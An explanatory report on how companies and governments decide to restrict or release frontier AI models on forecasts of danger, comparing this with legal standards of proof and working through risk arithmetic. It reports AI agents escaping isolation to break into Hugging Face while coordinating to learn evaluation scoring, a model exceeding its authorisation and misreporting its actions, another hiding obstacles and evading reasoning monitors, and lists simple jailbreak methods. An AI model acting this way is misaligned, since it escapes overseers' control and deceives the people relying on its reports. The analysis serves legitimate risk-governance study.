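# Restricting or releasing AI systems on forecasts of danger: what can be revised and what cannot

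## What does it mean to restrict or release an AI system?

Releasing an AI system means making it available to people outside the company that built it. Restricting one means limiting who may use it or what they may use it for. Restrictions range from a block on a few topics to full withdrawal. AI companies make most of these decisions and governments make some. They usually have to decide before the harm they fear has happened, so they act on a forecast of danger, a statement of how likely the system is to cause or enable a given harm.

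The dispute is mostly about frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses "frontier" for general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of the day. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of work. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology, and a developer cannot easily offer the harmless abilities without the others.

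A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs the model over huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware.

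Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers owned by the developer or a cloud provider. Users send requests through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that connects the model to their own software. Whoever runs those computers can filter requests, close an account or switch the model off. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Most such models are not fully open source, because the developer withholds the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a developer who publishes weights can no longer see what people do with the model or trace misuse to its source. It also calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model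 later but cannot close an open one.

### The choices a developer has

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of technical access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open. Decisions about danger also depend on who the users are and which safeguards remain active, so the practical choices differ slightly from those levels: internal use only, selected partners, general access with safeguards, general access without them, open weights, and later withdrawal.

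The most capable systems usually start in internal use, where the company makes decisions almost alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make these decisions than about public releases. A model kept inside the company can still be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with protections for each. That same month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased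 AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A company can instead give access only to partners it selects and vets itself, such as security firms or research institutes. In plans from October 2024, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic said it would judge partners by how far it could trust them and how beneficial their intended use was. Partners who pass may get a version with fewer filters than the public gets, so a company can restrict who uses a system while loosening the limits on how they use it. Partner access is often the first step of a staged release, in which the developer admits more users as evidence comes in.

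General access with safeguards is the usual commercial arrangement. Anyone may sign up, and the developer blocks or monitors some uses. The company again mostly applies its own standard. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturers, as Ziosi and colleagues observe. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. Governments can still intervene, as the US government did when it restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

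General access without safeguards makes sense for a model too weak to add much to anyone's ability to do harm, since filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate work. Safeguards are a matter of degree, and developers commonly publish rules of use even where they filter little.

A company decides only once whether to release a model's weights openly, and after that each person who downloads the model decides what to do with it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub have limited control. They can take a model off their sites, which stops many casual users from getting it, but they cannot remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

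A hosted model is simpler to withdraw, and more than one party can do it. OpenAI distinguishes the developer of a model from the "inference provider" that hosts and runs it and the "deployer" that serves it to end users. Sometimes one company fills all three roles. When the roles are separate, a cloud host can stop running a model that its developer would have kept available, and a government can order either the host or the developer to withdraw it.

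### Tests, safeguards and published promises

A capability test measures whether a model can do something that could contribute to harm, such as finding a flaw in software or correcting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Some tests are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model and adapt their methods as they go. Uplift studies compare how well two groups do a task, one with the model and one with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a danger in a test does not show that the danger is low. The testers may have had too little time or access, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

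A safeguard is a measure that makes a released model harder to misuse. The developer can build it into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Other safeguards operate outside the weights. In the October 2024 plans, Anthropic described four layers of these: vetting of users who need looser limits, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines conversations more closely, and a procedure for finding and fixing weaknesses. If one layer misses a request, the next may still stop it. Safeguards outside the weights work only while the developer or its host runs the model.

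Jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. People have written requests in Morse code, translated them into languages that were rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Developers train their models against known jailbreaks, but attackers find new ones. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on current models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Someone who has a model's weights has less need for jailbreaks, because a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals altogether.

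A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes how it will decide about dangerous models. Centrally, the company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, it will apply stated safeguards before going further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI's framework had two thresholds, according to a summary by Bengio and colleagues. A model at "High" required safeguards and security controls, and if a model reached "Critical", the company would halt further development until its protections met a stricter standard.

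Such promises may bind companies only weakly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Companies wrote of "severe" harm and "acceptable" risk without saying how either would be measured, and used phrases like "may consider" even for steps as large as pausing development. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. It requires large developers to publish one that also covers internal use, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

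Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold.

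### What a usable forecast contains

Thresholds describe what a model can do, but a decision about release needs an estimate of what will happen if people get the model. This estimate can be written as P(H within T | A) = p, where p is the probability that harm H occurs within period T under conditions of access A.

The harm has to be an event specific enough that people could later agree on whether it happened, and "catastrophic misuse" is too vague for that. The forecast should also state the conditions of access, because the same weights pose different dangers behind a filter than as a free download. Tse and colleagues stress that a change in how people deploy a model can alter its risk even when its abilities stay the same. The forecast needs a period, or the forecaster can always reply that the harm has yet to come. It also needs a probability, because "might" covers both one chance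 in two and one in a million, and nobody can weigh so vague a forecast against the benefits of release.

Many official statements lack some of these parts. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That was a reason for caution, but the companies named a harm without giving its probability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A forecaster needs to know whether a model has that ability, but also has to estimate how many people will try to use it this way, whether the safeguards will stop them and how long it might take.

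No event could show the warning "this model is dangerous" to be false. A forecast version, with invented figures, might be: "If the developer gives all paying customers hosted access to Model X on 1 March, with its filters on, there is a 10% probability that within twelve months the national cybersecurity agency will report that an attacker used Model X to break into a hospital's network and stop admissions for at least a day."

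A year later, anyone can check the forecast against the agency's reports. One result does not settle whether 10% was the right figure, because events with a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. But if a forecaster gives 10% to each of fifty separate events and twenty occur instead of the expected five or so, the forecaster has very probably been too optimistic. Critics can also dispute specific claims. One may argue that the figure should be 2% because hospitals have improved their defences. Another may object that the filters will not hold, so the stated conditions of access will not last the year.

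A forecast this precise can miss attacks because it counts only those that the agency traces to Model X, and tracing is even harder with open weights. If the developer withholds the model, the forecast's conditions of access are never met, and nobody finds out whether the forecast would have come true.

### The two possible errors

A developer or government acting on a forecast can restrict a model that would have done no harm, or release one that does harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem for policymakers, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

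A needless restriction harms the developer, which loses sales, and the people who would have used the model. Tse and colleagues list groups that benefit from open weights: security teams, who can run a model on their own machines to look for flaws; researchers, who can study its inner workings; and speakers of languages that large companies neglect, who can adapt it to their needs. When a developer withholds a model, these people go without or use a weaker one. Most will never know what they missed, so few will complain.

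A harmful release usually hurts its victims more than its developer. In the hospital example, the victims are patients, who may never have used the model and had no part in the decision to release it. The developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but Bengio and colleagues find that developers currently bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create. When a stranger has altered a model with open weights, it is also unclear who should be held responsible for the harm.

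A company that considers only its own gains and losses therefore has an incentive to release too readily. A developer also collects only part of the benefit of a release, and perhaps very little when it gives the weights away, which weakens that incentive. Still, employees at frontier companies told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company may hold back "even when it costs us." The probability of harm that justifies holding back depends on how the harm compares with the benefits lost by not releasing, and the company making that comparison bears only part of either loss.

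## How does deciding on a forecast differ from deciding on an established fact?

An established fact concerns something that has already happened. Either an attacker used a certain model to break into a hospital's network last March or nobody did, even if investigators never find out which. A forecaster can give only a probability that an attacker will do it next March, because that question has no answer yet. Courts have long had to decide both kinds of question, and they handle them differently.

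### Proof and probability

A court settles a disputed fact by applying a standard of proof. In most civil cases in English-speaking countries, the person suing has to show that the event more likely than not took place. If they do, the judge treats the event as certain. For example, if the evidence makes it 51% likely that a driver ran a red light, the injured cyclist recovers the whole loss, but at 49% the cyclist gets nothing.

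The High Court of Australia explained in *Malec v JC Hutton Pty Ltd* (1990) why this rule does not suit questions about the future. Malec had caught brucellosis, a disease that spreads from livestock, while working at a meatworks in Queensland, and it led to a lasting neurotic illness. The state's appeal court refused him damages for that illness because it thought his bad back would probably have brought on a similar one anyway. The High Court overturned that decision because nobody could prove how Malec would have fared without brucellosis, and the lower court had treated a likelihood as a certainty.

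Three of the five judges set out a different method for events that might yet happen, or that would have happened in other circumstances. For a past event, the court awards the full loss if the probability is above one half and nothing otherwise. For a future or hypothetical event, it multiplies the loss by the probability, unless the probability is below about 1% or above about 99%. For example, if an illness costs a worker $200,000 and there is a 30% chance that he would have fallen ill anyway, he receives 70% of the loss, or $140,000. The other two judges agreed that Malec should win but thought it undesirable to express such imprecise estimates as percentages. People raise the same objection to numerical forecasts about AI.

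A judge can set damages in proportion to a probability, because damages can be any amount. A developer who sees a 30% chance of serious harm from publishing a model's weights can't respond in proportion, because there is no way to partly publish them. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can admit fewer users or block more topics as the estimated danger rises.

### Correct forecasts of harm that never comes

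If the correct probability of a harm within a year is 5%, the year will pass without that harm 19 times in 20. A developer who releases a model despite such a warning will therefore usually see no harm, and the person who gave the warning will look alarmist. But a year without harm is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster said 5% and another said 50%. The first gave a harmless year a probability of 95% and the second gave it 50%, so such a year favours the first by 1.9 to 1. If the second forecaster had said 1%, a harmless year would hardly have distinguished the two (0.95 against 0.99), while a harmful one would have favoured the 5% forecaster by 5 to 1.

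A finding of fact is wrong if it is mistaken, but a decision based on a forecast can't be judged by its outcome alone, because a good decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out well. A critic has to ask whether the probability was reasonable given what the developer knew at the time.

### Acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Acting on a forecast can change whether the predicted event happens, while investigating a past event, such as last year's break-in, cannot change whether it took place. If a developer warns hospitals that a new model could help attackers get into their networks, the hospitals may prevent an attack by repairing their software, which would make the warning look mistaken.

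A decision about release needs two forecasts, one for each choice. Suppose the probability of a serious attack on a hospital within a year is 10% if a developer releases its model and 7% if it does not, because attackers also have other tools. The marginal risk of the release, meaning the risk it adds, is three percentage points, so restricting the model prevents three points of risk, not ten. Someone establishing a fact would ask only whether an attack happened, and the answer would not show which of the two forecasts was wrong.

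Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what users or the developer intended, to every external use in which Astra operates tools, even though this takes significant computing power. If Astra does little damage, that could be because it is well behaved or because the monitors are catching its mistakes.

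### Finality

Courts normally treat a finding of fact as final once any appeal is over, and the parties cannot reopen the dispute just because a year has passed. New evidence may show that the finding was wrong, but it does not change what happened.

A forecast can be right when it is made and wrong six months later without anyone having made a mistake. Attackers may discover a new jailbreak, hospitals may improve their defences, or a competitor may publish a model with the same abilities, which lowers the marginal risk of releasing the first one. A forecast about a model therefore needs a date, and a restriction based on it may remain in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

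The law sometimes makes a forecast final on purpose. A court that awards damages for future illness usually orders a single payment, and a claimant whose health later collapses ordinarily cannot claim more. Judges accept some inaccuracy to end the litigation. A developer with a hosted model has less reason to accept inaccuracy, because it can gather new evidence and change who has access.

### Danger as a judgement

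In Malec's case, the court already knew that his employer was liable and only had to decide how much it owed. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001) is much closer to restricting a model, because the British government wanted to act against someone because of what he might do. The Home Secretary had decided to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani cleric working in Oldham, over alleged links to an Islamist militant organisation. A specialist tribunal asked separately whether the government had proved each allegation to a high standard, and ruled in Rehman's favour.

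The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected that method. Lord Hoffmann wrote that the question was "not whether a given event happened but the extent of future risk". That requires judging the evidence as a whole, because several suspicious facts may together justify action even if none is enough alone. Lord Slynn added that when the government relies on specific past acts, fairness requires it to prove them to the ordinary civil standard. The minister may then draw conclusions about danger that cannot be proved, and need not wait for harm before acting.

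One obvious objection to deciding on a forecast is that the person under suspicion can do little to rebut it. Someone accused of attending a meeting can show that he was elsewhere, but he has no such evidence about what he will do next year. The Lords still allowed the tribunal to overturn a decision that had no factual basis or that no reasonable minister would have made. They otherwise gave the minister's view great weight, partly because ministers answer to the public through Parliament. An AI company that judges its own model has no such claim to deference. Lord Slynn's division of labour does carry over, so the company should prove the past conduct and argue openly for its conclusion about the future.

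### Regulating before harm is proved

American judges faced a similar problem with pollution. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives challenged an order from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act against emissions that "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers wanted proof that lead from petrol had actually harmed people. Such proof was hard to get because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, and doctors could not tell which source had poisoned a given child.

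The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a person can be in danger without being injured, so a law against endangering people must allow regulators to act before an injury occurs. Where the science was unsettled and the law was meant to be precautionary, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm could count, as could a large chance of lesser harm. The agency still needed evidence and sound reasoning, and the judges reviewed its studies in detail. Later measurements supported the agency. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were reducing their use of lead.

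Four years later, the Supreme Court demanded more of a different agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe, and chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the benzene case, the Court struck down the new limit. In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens wrote for four of the nine justices that OSHA had to find a "significant risk" at the existing level before it tightened the limit. A fifth justice voted to strike down the limit for other reasons.

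Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but not to prove that anyone would die. He gave a chance of one in a billion as plainly insignificant, and one in a thousand as a level that a reasonable person might well consider significant. In symbols, if r is a worker's probability of fatal illness and r* is the lowest probability that counts as significant, OSHA needed P(r ≥ r*) > 1/2. With r* at one in a thousand, OSHA could regulate a hazard expected to kill only one worker in a thousand, provided it had good evidence that the risk was that high. The opinion also allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain.

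The ruling made OSHA estimate the size of the danger instead of presuming it, but it also delayed the limit. OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. Until then, the law permitted 10 parts per million.

The two cases concerned different laws, so they do not contradict each other. Neither required the regulator to wait until people had been harmed, but they differ on how much it must know about the risk. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude danger from their models had an argument rather like OSHA's first one, with a plausible route to harm but no estimate of its size. They could act on it because a company does not need a court's permission to limit its own product. A government imposing the same limits on an unwilling company might have to show more, depending on the law it used.

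### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the same month as its training pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been preparing to launch it in October. The Wall Street Journal described the model as a likely major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (as relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

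The central facts are two test results. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on both tests. One test measured whether the model stayed within its authorisation, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. An agent asked to tidy one folder would fail the first test if it deleted files in another folder, and the second if it then told the user that it had changed nothing else.

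Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two may well be connected. An agent that keeps trying when it is blocked will finish more tasks than one that gives up, but it will also more often meet a limit that it could get around.

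GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard. OpenAI had used the break-in at Hugging Face that summer as the basis for a test of whether a model stays within its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. GPT-6.1 could therefore have done worse than Astra and still better than Sol.

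None of these results is a forecast of what GPT-6.1 would have done to its users. To make such a forecast from them, a forecaster needs at least four quantities: the number of tasks people would give the model, the share in which it would exceed its authorisation, the share of those cases that monitoring would miss, and the share of the missed cases that would cause serious loss. Multiplying them gives the expected number of serious losses.

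Suppose, with invented figures, that customers give a model 10 million tasks a day, it oversteps its authorisation in one of every 10,000, monitors miss a tenth of those cases, and one missed case in 100 does serious damage. That makes one serious loss a day, and a second model that oversteps twice as often would cause two. If only one missed case in 100,000 did serious damage, the first model would cause one serious loss in about 1,000 days and the second would cause one in about 500. The two models' test results would be the same in both scenarios, but the danger would differ a thousandfold. Tests of whether a model stays within its authorisation give evidence about only one of these four quantities, the rate of overstepping, and only to the extent that the test resembles real work.

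Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle whose brakes it knew sometimes failed. He saw no reason to hold an AI agent to a lower standard. His statement, published in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, called the risk to the public real, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model OpenAI had halted was to cause harm.

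The two remarks are compatible if some faults are bad enough to stop a release without a calculation. Engineers know well how brake failure leads to crashes, so a carmaker need not estimate the number of deaths before holding back a defective car. Holding back a release also does little harm when customers have a substitute, and OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra. But all brakes fail at some rate, and car safety depends on keeping that rate very low. We can't derive an acceptable rate for an AI agent from this comparison, and we have much less experience of how often an agent's overstepping leads to damage. Jain explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not say where the bar was.

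In the same set of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of such choices. He warned against simply training a model to pass the tests it had failed, since the improvement might not extend beyond them. Baronchelli pointed out that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests on a single agent do not predict, and that the size of the group can change the result.

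News reports disagreed about how final the decision was. Gangwar described a cancellation, Beaumont described a delay, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described something in between. A developer could reasonably drop one version permanently while treating the forecast behind that choice as provisional. OpenAI soon had a newer version to assess.

### The release of GPT-6.2

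OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both became available that day in ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and the API.

OpenAI's own results on honest reporting were still worse for its two new models than for GPT-6 Astra. In highlights that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company acknowledged that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, wrote that the technology site The New Stack had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but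 noted that the headline did not name the model used for comparison. Without the underlying rate, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

The highlights gave no separate result for staying within authorisation. They covered it only in a general statement that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that simulate agents at work. That suggests the fault had shrunk since GPT-6.1, but staying within authorisation could be an exception because the statement applies only to most evaluations.

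OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both honesty and staying within its limits, and released GPT-6.2, which did worse on at least one of them. The decisions may be consistent. GPT-6.1 may have been much less honest than GPT-6.2, or its overstepping may have decided the matter, since an agent that exceeds its limits and also conceals it is more dangerous than one that does only one of these. The safeguards had also changed. OpenAI described those for GPT-6.2 as its strongest yet, and better monitoring lowers the expected harm even if the model behaves no better. But the results for both models are comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

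Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, drew a less favourable conclusion. OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He argued that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means safety is getting worse. If he is right, two models with identical results can justify different forecasts, because the results of a model that recognises tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them.

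### California's lawsuit

The day before that release, California sued OpenAI over a past event, the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and the independent evaluator METR reconstructed it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

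California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can establish what the agents did from logs and messages, to the ordinary standard of proof. But to decide whether the attack was foreseeable, it has to ask what a careful company would have predicted before July from the information it had then. Although the attack has already happened, the allegation concerns a forecast that OpenAI made badly or failed to make.

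People find it difficult to reconstruct how likely a harm seemed before it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave participants evidence about whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Some had to decide in advance, and three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others learned that the city had not taken the precautions and that a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent. A procedure meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference. OpenAI could fairly ask a court to guard against this effect, but the effect does not make every claim of foreseeability wrong.

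GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases in a test that OpenAI built after the break-in. The test shows that the company could measure this tendency, but it did not have the figure in July. OpenAI might argue that the safeguards it applies to public versions of its models would have prevented the incident. In court, that argument could help California, because it would imply that the company already had the means to prevent the incident and ran the evaluation with weaker safeguards.

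The best evidence of what OpenAI could foresee would be a dated forecast from before the event, with a probability and the reasons for it. A low probability with good reasons would help the company, even though the break-in then happened. Because a high probability would help California, a company's lawyers have a motive to discourage its staff from writing such forecasts down.

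## How is the danger of an unreleased model forecast?

A company that writes down a forecast has to connect something it can measure, such as a model's score on a virology exam, to the harm it fears, such as an epidemic. Forecasters do this by estimating in turn what the model can do, who will get access to it, how many of those people will attempt the harm, how much the model will raise their chance of success, and how bad a success would be. Tests give good evidence about what the model can do but almost none about how many people will attempt the harm.

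### From ability to harm

A forecast begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what resources they have and which steps they would have to complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first (CB-1), people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. In the second (CB-2), a better-funded team with expert help develops a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A clear summary of published research might help the first group a lot and the second hardly at all, so the same test result can support a different forecast for each group.

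Many companies are vaguer. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared companies' thresholds for cyberattack and found that they typically had little connection to a specific threat model. The AI developer Magic set one of the more precise thresholds. It described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, but said only that this attacker would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

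Once a forecaster has a threat model, they can write the harm that a release adds per year as (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × D, where N is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from one success. The subscript 1 refers to the case where the developer releases the model, and 0 to the case where it does not.

As an invented example, suppose that two groups a year try to spread a dangerous pathogen, and that releasing the model would raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The release would add 2 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.04 successful attacks a year, or an average of one every 25 years. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the release would cause 40 expected deaths a year, although most years would pass without any.

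This assumes that both groups get the model's help and that the release prompts no new attempts. If filters stop the model from helping in three attempts out of four, the addition falls to 0.01. If the release leads to a third attempt each year, the addition rises to 3 × 0.03 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.07. A forecaster who knows the uplift exactly could therefore still be badly wrong about the danger.

Nobody knows any of these figures exactly. If the number of attempts and the gain in success could each be three times higher or lower than the best guess, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.004 extra attacks a year to 0.36, or from one every 225 years to more than one every three years. If the errors are independent, both guesses are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If each threefold range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the answer is roughly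 0.008 to 0.19, which is still more than a twentyfold difference. Even if an experiment measured the gain in success exactly, uncertainty about the number of attempts would leave a range from 0.013 to 0.12.

### Capability tests

Fixed tests, or benchmarks, are the easiest evidence to gather about what a model can do. A developer can run them on every new version and compare the scores. On a virology exam that includes images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two longer tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat any score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable.

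A benchmark can understate a model's abilities if testers don't draw out its best performance. Anthropic therefore also tests versions that it has not trained to refuse, equips them with search and other tools, and reports the highest score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises testers to also try the extra training and add-on tools that outsiders might use, especially before an open-weights release.

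Benchmarks can also overstate danger because they leave out much of the work an attack requires. Meta's biology tests for one of its models covered only knowledge and experimental design. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes them as "not comprehensive across all capabilities that could be enabling in real-world use".

Companies often compare the results of such tests directly with a capability threshold and leave out the later links. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical for cyberattack because, in testing, the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack on its own. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI (2026), but the company still released it, with safeguards.

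### Uplift trials

An uplift trial comes closer to what the forecaster needs, especially if participants are randomly assigned to use either the model or only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off, and 5.2% of that group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet.

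The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. Its planners had assumed success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

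The gap between exam scores and laboratory results has several possible causes. Novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Physical skill matters too, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) identifies building a biological agent as the stage where people often fail at technical execution.

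Novices gain much more in computer-based tests than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 people without a biology background answered questions and did computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the trial's result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. A forecaster who put that figure into the chain as the rise in a novice's chance of making a weapon would probably overstate the danger. The laboratory result could understate it, because models have improved since mid-2025 and a determined attacker may use them more skilfully than a volunteer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their laboratory result as a worst case.

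Gupta and colleagues ran a trial for Amazon covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 527 participants, none of them experts, wrote attack plans for invented scenarios, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. Amazon decided in advance that the model's help would count as material only if it produced a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people improving an existing one. The model met this threshold only for radiological plans. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer met the threshold.

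Amazon set the rule before seeing the results, so it could not choose a convenient standard afterward. But the plans' chance of success was still the specialists' guess, because nobody can ethically carry out such plans. The trial also shows that impressive answers are weak evidence of danger, since specialists judged at least some of the model's instruction to be of expert quality in all four fields, yet in three of them the plans did not improve enough to count under the rule.

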